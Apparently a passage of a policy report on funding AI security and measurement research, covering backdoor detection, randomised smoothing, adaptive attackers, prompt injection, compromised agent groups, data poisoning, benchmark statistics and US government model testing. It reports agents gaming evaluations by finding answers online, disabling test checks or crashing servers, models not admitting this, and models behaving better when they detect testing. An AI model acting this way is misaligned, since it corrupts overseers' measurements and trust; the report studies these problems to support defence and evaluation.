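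Testing for backdoors poses a different difficulty because the tester doesn't know the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and a trigger may be longer or may not be a phrase at all. In a fair trial, one team would plant backdoors in some models and another would try to find them without help, much as in TrojAI, IARPA's programme on detecting backdoors. The trial should include clean models, because otherwise a detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score.

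### Certified robustness

Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to prove that a large classifier withstands small evasion attacks. To classify a photograph, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. If an attacker changes the photograph slightly, most of the noisy copies look much as they would have without the change, so the vote can shift only a little.

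The guarantee covers every change smaller than a radius R:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, or how strong it is.
- pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. To be safe, engineers use a low estimate.
- pB is the probability that it gets the second most common answer, for which they use a high estimate.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

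If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. To see whether a change falls within this radius, engineers square the change to each number in the image, add the squares and take the square root of the sum.

That may be a lot or a little, depending on the attack. Suppose the image has 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who alters only one number could change it by almost two thirds of its range without affecting the answer. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the whole image, the guarantee covers only about 0.0017 per number, less than half of one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. A sticker on a road sign changes many numbers by a large amount, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

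Stronger noise doesn't always increase R. If σ doubles to 1 but the classifier gives its main answer on only 70% of the copies and the second answer on 30%, R falls to about 0.52. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since a classifier can be consistently wrong. Engineers have to estimate the probabilities by running the model many times on each input, so the guarantee has a small chance of error and requires a lot of computation.

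### Why certificates don't carry over to language models

This method suits images because their numbers can change by tiny amounts, which words can't. No simple measure of distance between texts matches what matters to a reader, because adding "not" to an order reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. Instead of adding noise, a system can delete random words and so certify that its answer would stay the same if a few words changed. But an attacker who uses prompt injection can add a whole page.

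Voting is also difficult when a model generates text. A thousand noisy copies of a photograph might produce 900 votes for "truck", but a thousand altered copies of a report would probably produce a thousand different summaries, with no obvious way to choose a winner. Smoothing could still work for narrower decisions about text, such as whether a message asks for someone's password.

Agents are even harder to certify because each action depends on the results of earlier ones, so a small change at the start can lead to an entirely different situation by step 20. An agent also can't repeat a real action, such as sending an email, a thousand times to find the most common version. Engineers could certify one decision inside the agent, such as whether to allow a payment, but the guarantee would not cover the whole task.

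Researchers who propose to certify a language model should therefore state exactly which changes the certificate covers and why a real attacker would keep to them. If it covers only "up to five changed words", reviewers should ask what happens when the attacker adds a paragraph. Mathematics is often better applied to fixed limits on what an agent may do, like the limit on the hospital pump.

### Why defences fail against attackers who adapt

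A team that develops a defence usually tests it on attacks it already knows, but real attackers see the defence first and then look for a way round it. A filter that has learned to recognise the wording of old attacks can look almost perfect in such a test and still fail when someone rewrites them. Google's probes had this problem with attackers who kept adjusting their prompts. Vassilev cites worse results for agents, from a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues in which prompt attacks succeeded almost every time.

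Repeated attempts help even an unskilled attacker. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and more than a 99% chance in 500. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. DARPA expects AI attackers to make thousands of attempts per second, and at that speed the same filter would fail in less than a second.

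The time, effort and money an attacker needs are a better measure of a defence than the share of attacks it blocks. In NIST's June 2026 announcement, Vassilev says that finding an unknown flaw in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state. Looking for attacks on language models takes fewer resources, because the attacker can write them in ordinary language. A funder could ask how many hours, attempts or dollars a capable attacker needs to break the system with the defence and without it.

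The second AI Forge challenge is to build defences that respond to an attacker's behaviour over time. Researchers would model what an attacker knows and wants, then use the model to detect probing and respond in proportion to the risk. If the system with the 99% filter also closed an account after 20 suspicious attempts, each account would give the attacker an 18% chance of success, and a successful attack would take five or six accounts on average. Where accounts are hard to get, as on a classified network, closing them may protect the system better than improving the filter.

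The countermeasure can also harm honest users. If it wrongly locks out one in 1,000 of them each day at an agency with 20,000 users, 20 people a day can't do their work. An attacker might also trigger lockouts deliberately. DARPA wants defences that preserve the mission, so teams should report both the resources an attacker needs and the number of honest users affected. Outsiders, as well as the team that builds the defence, should try to attack it. They should know how it works and have enough time to adapt their attacks, and the funder should set aside money for them at the start.

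### Groups of agents

The third challenge concerns agents that work together when an enemy may control some of them. A captured agent could feed the others false information, or several captured agents could coordinate an attack from within. DARPA asks for secure communication protocols, incentives that resist manipulation, and ways to detect and isolate a captured agent while the others keep working.

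Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s: how a group can agree on a plan when some of its members are traitors. If the members exchange unsigned messages, they can agree as long as fewer than a third of them are traitors. A group of seven can therefore cope with two. This result is attractive for defence because it holds however clever the traitors are.

Whether a group of AI agents can withstand an attack depends on how many of them the enemy captures, and they may not fail separately. If they all run on the same model, a prompt that captures one will probably capture the rest. Using models from different companies may help, but models that learned from much the same web pages could share weaknesses. Honest agents can also agree on a wrong answer if they all believe the same forged report. Research on whether attacks spread between agents would be more valuable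 than another proof that assumes they don't. A useful test would capture one agent in a group of seven and measure how often the others follow and how much of the task the group still completes.

Research on groups of agents may also lack funding from other sources. *Expert Survey*, a study of research priorities by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists measuring and monitoring such groups among the areas that experts agreed on but that have too little funding for the risk. The institute thinks less than $10 million over two years could have an immediate effect on a short list of areas, including this one.

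### Systems that keep learning

The fourth challenge is to protect systems that learn continuously from new data after deployment. DARPA takes the policy position, before the research begins, that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks. It argues that periodic retraining may be too slow when an enemy changes tactics.

The poisoning results are a reason for caution. Suppose a system learns from 10,000 reports a day and 250 poisoned reports are enough to create a backdoor. An attacker who plants 25 a day, or 0.25% of the reports, would reach that number in ten days. One who plants a single report a day would take about eight months. Nobody has shown that the number applies to continual learning, and the slower attack might fail because the clean reports in between could gradually erase the backdoor. A good early project would be to find out how slowly an attacker can plant reports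 and still succeed.

DARPA also wants systems to tell a real change in the world from planted data. This is hard at the start of a war, when it matters most, because genuine reports suddenly look unlike earlier ones and a cautious system would reject them. DARPA also aims to remove bad data's influence without retraining the whole model. A team would have to show that the hidden behaviour is gone and not just harder to trigger.

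Every project under this challenge should compare its continuously learning system with a fixed model that engineers check and retrain every week. If continuous learning improves results only slightly, an agency has little reason to accept a permanent opening for attackers. A model can also look up new reports without learning from them. It is still exposed to prompt injection, but deleting a bad report removes most of the problem. This challenge deserves less money than the others unless applicants can name a mission for which weekly retraining is too slow.

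### Credible benchmarks

The last of the five challenges is to measure robustness well enough for officials to base decisions on the results. DARPA wants a common list of attackers' actions, uniform measures of performance under attack, and ways to turn the findings of red teams (people who attack a system to test it) into tests that others can repeat. It has experience of this from GARD, its earlier programme on defending AI against deceptive inputs.

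It is hard to design a test that anyone can repeat and that also reflects how attackers adapt. A fixed list of 1,000 harmful prompts gives comparable results, but developers will soon train their models to resist those prompts. A test with a skilled human attacker is more realistic, but two attackers may get very different results. Organisers could instead fix the attackers' resources. For example, every system might face three teams, each with 40 hours, 5,000 attempts and a full description of the defences. The organisers would report how many teams succeeded and how long they took. The result would hold only within those limits, since a system that withstands 40 hours of attack may not withstand 400.

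Such tests also have to cover the whole system. A model that resists every harmful prompt may still be unsafe if one of its tools accepts commands from anybody. DARPA's SABER programme on red teams for military AI covers attacks on complete systems. A university team could therefore check whether its benchmark ranks systems in the same order as SABER's red teams do.

### The National Academies' agenda

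NSF has also funded an independent view of what AI security research needs. It gave the National Academy of Sciences a $250,000 EAGER grant for the year to August 2026 to hold a workshop and write an issue paper with a research agenda, according to the award record. The National Academies advise the government on science and bring together experts from universities and industry.

The workshop took place in Washington on 20 and 21 April 2026. D'Amico (2026), in *Securing AI Systems*, reported that the workshop would inform the paper, which is to set out priorities and gaps for the research community. The paper was still in progress in August, according to the project page, the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, and does not seem to have been published since. The best available guide to its likely contents is the workshop programme, the National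 Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), which shows the topics the organisers chose but not what anyone concluded.

| Subject | AI Forge's robustness challenges | Academies' workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Own challenge | No session of its own |
| Adaptive attackers | Own challenge | Close to the session on modelling threats |
| Agents | Own challenge, on groups of agents | Own session, on agents in general |
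| Continual learning | Own challenge | No session of its own |
| Measurement | Own challenge | Own session |
| Adapting conventional security | No challenge of its own | Own session |

The two agree most on agents and measurement, and probably on attackers who adapt. Some of this agreement may come from an overlap in contributors, since DARPA and NIST staff took part in the workshop and Vassilev sat on its panel about agents. The workshop also covered uses outside national security, in scientific research, drug discovery and finance.

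The clearest difference is in conventional security. One session examined how well its established principles apply to AI, such as limiting each user's access to what they need, keeping audit records and using several layers of defence. AI Forge covers some of this under "control", in its challenge on containing agents, but its robustness challenges focus more on new methods. That may leave a gap, because old methods can be the cheapest protection. If the summarising model can't send messages outside the office, a hidden instruction to leak a report will fail even if the model follows it. Companies already sell access controls, so public money should fund research on which principles work for AI agents and where they fail.

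Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents a third agenda, a paper that the AI security company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, with advice from more than 20 experts. Its themes include policy and cooperation between government and industry as well as engineering. Cooperation matters to technical research too, because university teams can't study attacks on deployed systems if the affected companies keep the details secret. An agency could require companies in the programme to share records of these attacks once they have had time to repair the flaws.

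## Funding research on measurement

Most of the projects described so far would be judged by a number, such as the share of lies a probe catches or the hours an attacker needs to break a system. If that number is wrong, an agency may renew the wrong project, and testers may approve a system they should have rejected. Government has more experience with measurement research than with any other part of the field, because NIST and its predecessor have worked on measurement since 1901.

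### What measurement science requires

Metrology is the science of measurement. When a laboratory reports that a part weighs 1.000 kg, give or take 0.002 kg, it has defined what it measured, checked its scale against a trusted reference and worked out how far off the result could be. Another laboratory that repeats the measurement should get the same answer within the stated limits.

AI evaluation seldom meets this standard. There is no reference model for "reasoning", and two teams can get different scores on the same benchmark because they word the instructions differently. Even the same team may get different answers to the same question, because generative models sample their output from a probability distribution (Dobriban, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, 2025).

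CAISI has published a list of open questions about how to improve AI measurement in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman. The paper describes AI measurement as an emerging field and states that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The questions concern whether a test is valid, how to interpret its results and how to measure AI in real use. The list is a good basis for a funding call, although CAISI doesn't rank the questions.

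NIST also runs an online Metrology Center that collects metrics, methods and tools. NIST states that it has not necessarily validated the methods listed there or found them suitable, so users have to decide for themselves which to trust.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. CAISI gives the example of a model that answers mathematics problems accurately and is therefore said to be capable of "mathematical reasoning", which is a much broader claim.

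Suppose a supplier tells the intelligence office that its summarising model is 98% faithful, because 98% of the names and numbers in its summaries also appear in the sources. The earlier summary that reported rescued people as killed would score 100% on this measure. The supplier has measured how well the model copies names and numbers, which is only part of faithfulness.

The office could check the measure by asking analysts to sort 200 summaries into faithful and unfaithful without seeing the scores. If the faithful summaries average 98% and the unfaithful ones 97%, the measure is nearly useless. Researchers could also edit the summaries to check that the score stays the same when they paraphrase a sentence and falls when they change "rescued" to "killed". Both checks cost little compared with building a benchmark, and a funder could require them before paying for the full benchmark.

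Tests written for people need particular care, because we know roughly what else a person who passes a physics exam can do but can't assume the same of a model. In NIST's analysis of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the models found each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found an even greater mismatch across 19 kinds of simple task, where those that people found hardest tended to be the easiest for models. People often made mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects in pictures. The researchers wrote all the tasks to make models fail, so only the order of difficulty is informative.

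### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

A valid test can still give a misleading result if evaluators get the statistics wrong. In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which presents statistical methods for analysing benchmarks. In its summary, *New Report*, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions. Someone deciding whether to use a model usually needs to know its generalized accuracy, because real work will bring new questions.

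Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets 70% of the 1,000 answers right. The standard error indicates how far the score is typically off by chance. If all the answers were independent, it would be:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

But a model that answers a question correctly once tends to answer it correctly again, so ten answers to one question provide much less evidence than one answer to each of ten questions. To allow for this, evaluators multiply the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tries per question and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same question. If m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the multiplier is about 2.3, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the 1,000 answers provide about as much evidence as 182 independent ones.

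Now suppose a rival model scores 74% on a test of the same size and with the same correlation, and its maker claims a lead of four points. The evidence for that lead depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Standard error of the lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All answers treated as independent | 2.0 | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| Benchmark accuracy on the same 100 questions | 1.4 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
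| Generalized accuracy, each model tested on different questions | 4.7 | −5.2 to 13.2 |
| Generalized accuracy, both models tested on the same questions | 2.1 | −0.1 to 8.1 |

The last row uses an assumed correlation of 0.8 between the two models' average scores on each question. Using the same questions for both models helps because neither gets an easier set. Even so, the results show only that the rival is better on these 100 questions, and its lead on similar questions could still be due to chance. NIST found real pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

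Evaluators can avoid overconfidence about the wider class by averaging the ten tries for each question and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. This gives 3.4 points without estimating ρ.

By the same arithmetic, asking each of the 100 questions 100 times instead of ten would reduce the standard error only from 3.4 points to 3.3, and would take ten times as much computing. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 1.4. New questions are expensive when experts have to write them, but they are usually the better use of a benchmark's budget. No formula can correct for a benchmark that has only tidy questions when the real work is messy.

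NIST recommends that evaluators who want to learn more from the same data consider generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, which can give narrower margins of error and reveal questions that may be faulty. It also requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

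This approach can also separate two kinds of unreliability. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on both a task with small tables and a task on whether arguments were logically valid. On the table task, they were more consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. In the extreme case, a model would always get the same 83 of 100 questions right and the other 17 wrong, so asking again would not help. If it had an 83% chance of getting each question right, taking the majority of five independent answers would raise its accuracy to 96%. An operator needs to know which kind of unreliability a model has before trying to correct it.

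Margins of error in AI evaluations usually leave out mistakes by the grader, which is often another AI model. Suppose 1% of summaries contain an invented fact, and the grader misjudges 5% of the summaries that contain one and 5% of those that don't. It will flag about 5.9% of all summaries, and a larger sample will narrow the margin of error without correcting that figure. After ARIA 0.1, its pilot evaluation of AI risks and impacts, NIST listed methods for carrying uncertainty through a measurement as unfinished work. A funder could support this research at fairly low cost, since it depends more on people rechecking grades than on large computers.

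### Consistency on simple tasks

CAISI also asks how a test can distinguish average performance from the worst case. *Humanity's First Exam*, which researchers at Google released in November 2026, is an attempt to do so. Its 544 prompts are meant to be easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

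Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to 18 models six times. They used the results to estimate each model's consistency, or how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four prompts in a family four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged only 86% on consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

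Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 98% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because most of its errors came from a few prompts it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes.

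Among the 12 best models, failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the same family, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20, so testing a single wording can miss a failure that a small change would reveal. At a correlation of 0.15, a family of four prompts provides about as much evidence as 2.8 unrelated ones, and variants are probably cheaper to write than new questions. This may not hold for harder tasks.

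The researchers kept only prompts that at least one older model had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The scores also don't show that people are more consistent than models, because the researchers tested people only on the original prompts, of which individuals got 90.8% right. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, a problem that would matter little to an office that works only with text.

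### Models that cheat on tests

A score can also be wrong because the model found a way to earn it without doing the task. CAISI looked for this in its own records by building an AI tool to search the logs of its past tests of agents. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works in practice. They found agents that obtained information revealing the solution and others that took advantage of flaws in the automatic grader:

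| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

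People at CAISI confirmed each of these successes, but the tool may have missed others, so the true rates could be higher. The benchmarks also involved different sets of models, so the figures can't show which model cheats most. Unsuccessful attempts seemed much more common than successful ones.

Even the low rates can matter when two models' scores are close. In the example of the four-point lead, if the rival earned 4.8 of its 74 points by cheating and the first model never cheated, the rival would really be slightly worse.

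Rare cheating is also hard to find by reading a sample of logs. If 0.3% of logs contain a successful cheat, someone who reads 100 at random has a 26% chance of seeing one. Hamin and Edelman therefore suggest that evaluators review logs with the help of AI tools, close loopholes, tell agents the rules clearly, and agree on which tools agents may use in each benchmark.

CAISI ran these tests on models that are now more than a year old, but newer ones still cheat. CyberScoop quoted a 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on hacking tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic: "Every model we have tested for this behavior attempted to cheat." The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

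A useful research project would measure how many cheats the detection tools miss. Researchers could plant 50 known cheats among 1,000 logs and count how many a tool finds. If it found 40, the 4.8% in the table would suggest a true rate of about 6%, provided the planted cheats were as hard to find as real ones.

A model that recognises a test and behaves better than usual is hard to catch, because the test log may show nothing wrong. Apollo Research's *All Governance Papers* summarises the company's advice to NIST to speed up research on evaluating misaligned models, including ways to deal with models that know they are being tested. This research deserves public money because the problem affects the credibility of nearly every safety test.

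### Baselines and effects in the field

An error rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. An office might reject a model that invents facts in 2% of its summaries if it doesn't know that its analysts make errors in 3% of their own. The office also needs to test analysts who use the model, because they might catch most of its mistakes and reach 1%, or trust it too much and end up at 4%.

NIST is working on guidance for this kind of comparison. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft on measuring uplift, or how much using AI improves people's ability to do something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft, Special Publication 2400-801, until 22 February 2027.

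Guidance on ordinary benchmarks is further along but still seems unfinished. NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark for a given purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. The comment period closed on 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. NIST did not list a final version among CAISI's updates in early December.

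Other governments' guidance won't fill every gap. NAAIMES (2026), the international network for AI measurement to which CAISI belongs, left the interpretation of results out of its best-practice document. For the special problems of testing agents, it referred readers to sources including the NIST draft.

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, deals with the period after a system's release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divided monitoring into six categories:

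- whether the system still works as intended;
- whether the service stays up across its infrastructure;
- how well it works for the people who use it;
- whether it withstands attacks and misuse;
- whether it complies with rules;
- what large-scale effects it has on people.

The report identifies unsolved problems but does not give instructions. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident tracking. They also lacked shared information about data, model components and past incidents. A research agency could help with the methods, but companies would probably have to agree to provide the information.

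A field study can be fairly simple. The office could give the summarising tool to a randomly chosen half of its analysts for three months and compare the errors that reach commanders. If the tool also speeds up the work, the researchers should count errors per report as well as in total. Finding the errors is the hard part, because someone has to reread a sample of reports from both groups without knowing who had the tool.

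This kind of research takes patience and continuity, which NIST may have trouble providing. Four of the eight people who wrote NIST AI 800-4 had left the agency by the time it was published. An agency that funds field studies at universities should probably commit to several years of funding, so that the same team can keep studying a system when its model changes.

### NIST's testbed and consortium

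A benchmark loses much of its value once developers can train on its questions. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a sequestered testbed, where NIST keeps the test data hidden from developers. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), organisations can submit either a private dataset with a task, or a model to be tested. NIST then runs the models and publishes their scores with measures of uncertainty.

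AITE started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests in four phases. The initial tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. They are reasonable choices for trying out the system, but they concern usefulness to science and industry more than safety. NIST's *FAQs* on the programme warn that scores on the current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

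Keeping test questions secret helps prevent models from being trained on them, but it also makes faulty questions harder to find, because outsiders can't check them. *Humanity's First Exam* had 251 families of prompts left after the originals were tested on people. A further audit removed 115 of them for problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers. A secret test with similar faults could misrank models for years. Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their prompts and kept the rest private. The same policy would be sensible for AITE where the data's owner agrees. NIST could also let independent reviewers inspect the private prompts under a confidentiality agreement.

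A developer could also inflate its score by submitting many versions of a model and advertising the best result. If 20 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about one point, the best score will be nearly two points too high on average. NIST could prevent this by limiting entries or publishing every result.

NIST brings outside expertise into this work through its AI Consortium, which it says has more than 290 member organisations under a cooperative research agreement. The AI Action Plan calls for NIST to use the consortium to develop new measurement science. Consortium members also took part in the largest of the three workshops on monitoring. In March 2026 NIST said it planned to "re-envision" the consortium but did not explain how.

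A consortium such as NIST's is well suited to finding where current tests fail and trying new methods in many settings. It is less suited to choosing benchmarks, because companies may favour measures on which their own products do well. If NIST does use the consortium for this, it should publish who proposed each benchmark and have people without a product at stake make the final choice.

### Whether better measurement makes systems safer

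Measuring a failure doesn't fix it. If an office learns precisely how often its tool invents facts, say in 1.2% of summaries, the tool will keep inventing them at the same rate. A sceptic could reasonably argue that the money would do more good if it paid for repairs. NIST has not established whether its own standards work, either. Its report on the subject only sketches a possible way to find out whether AI standards achieve goals such as reducing harm.

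The value of a measurement depends on the decisions it changes. Suppose the office must choose between two tools, one that makes up facts in 1% of its summaries and one that does so in 3%, and doesn't know which is which. At 1,000 summaries a month, a random choice would result in an average of 20 bad summaries. A test that picks the better tool 90% of the time would reduce this average to 12, without any improvement in either tool. But if the office has already signed a contract that it can't leave, the same test wouldn't prevent any bad summaries until the contract ends.

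Poor measurement can also do harm. In Google's training run, for example, engineers who relied on word counts would have kept a change that hid more of the model's cheating. Repairs and measurement therefore can't be funded entirely separately, since nobody can tell whether a repair worked without a sound test.

A benchmark has little value if nobody uses it to make decisions. Researchers can publish another ranking of models fairly easily, and companies may respond by training for the test instead of making the system safer. A funder can guard against this by asking applicants who would use the measurement and what result would change that person's mind. Naming a procurement officer who would accept an error rate of 1% but reject 3% makes a much better case than promising only a more accurate leaderboard.

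## Connecting research to operational testing

A procurement officer can reject a summarising tool for a 3% error rate only after someone has tested it. The tester depends on research to know what to count, which reports to try and whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers also depend on testers, because only an office with real reports can find out how often a failure seen in the laboratory happens in use. Its analysts may notice failures that nobody in the laboratory thought of.

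### Who tests frontier models now

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

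Companies often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack but succeeds at 60% of those it accepts, a test of the public version would show a success rate of 3%. A security agency needs to know the 60% rate, which is what someone who got around the refusals would achieve. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

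The Commerce Department later removed the May announcement from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Several federal officials had questioned whether the government should hold unreleased models, since foreign spies might try to steal them. The removal doesn't show that the agreements ended. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily.

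Some of CAISI's work relates more directly to procurement. NIST announced that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

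### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified way to measure the cyber abilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold. NIST has only a consultative role in this work.

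The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get access, and help choose those partners. Trump ruled out reading the order as authorising mandatory licensing.

Officials finished the framework around the deadline and presented it to companies on 4 August. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The framework was still not public on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what is publicly known comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During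 the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, which makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix problems.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This gap is odd from a tester's point of view, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad result but can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

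The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the question of what happens if the 30 days run out while testers and developers still disagree. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it might fear retaliation. The center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, also doubts that CISA can do the work after losing a third of its staff.

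Officials have already made one large decision without the new process, whose classified tests could not have existed at the time. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

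Cyber ability is also only a small part of what agencies need to know about a model. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A test of hacking ability doesn't measure those properties or how often a model invents facts.

### What the industry accord adds

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord has four layers of protection: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.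 It also leaves room for later legislation.

The audits come closest to operational testing, but an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without running the model. How much the audits add will depend on who chooses the auditors, whether the auditors can test the model themselves and who sees the results. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems fair for now, since a voluntary accord does not oblige a company to act on a bad audit.

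### What a run without failures can show

However well an agency organises its tests, the number of trials limits what it can learn from them. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%. A system that fails once in 100 trials would therefore rarely produce a perfect record of 300, which is why the office's 300 clean drafts could rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. The same formula gives the number of trials needed to rule out lower rates:

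| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Time at 1,000 trials a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 years |

A single failure during testing raises the last requirement to about 474,000 trials. Simulated trials can run much faster, but the result then depends on how closely the simulation resembles real use.

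These figures are optimistic, because ten tries on the same report may amount to only one independent trial. If the person or model grading the answers misses one failure in five, a 1% limit on the failure rate becomes 1.25%. The figures also don't cover reports unlike those in the test.

### How knowing the cause helps

Suppose researchers establish that the summarising model invents a casualty figure only when a report leads the reader to expect a number and doesn't give one. The office searches its archive and finds that one report in 1,000 is like this. Testers then collect 300 such reports, and the model passes on all of them. Its failure rate on these reports is below about 1%, so its rate across all reports is below:

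0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The testers have reached a result in 300 trials that would otherwise take 300,000. They can also adjust it without repeating the tests when conditions change. If a war makes such reports 20 times as common, the limit becomes 1 in 5,000.

Testing can be reduced this way only if the known cause is the only cause of invented figures. Suppose the model used to invent 100 figures in every 100,000 reports, 80 of them for the known reason, and engineers removed that cause completely. The model would pass all 300 special trials but still invent 20 figures in every 100,000 reports, or 1 in 5,000, for reasons that nobody has studied. A causal explanation that accounts for most failures is very useful for repairs, but it isn't enough to certify that failures are rare.

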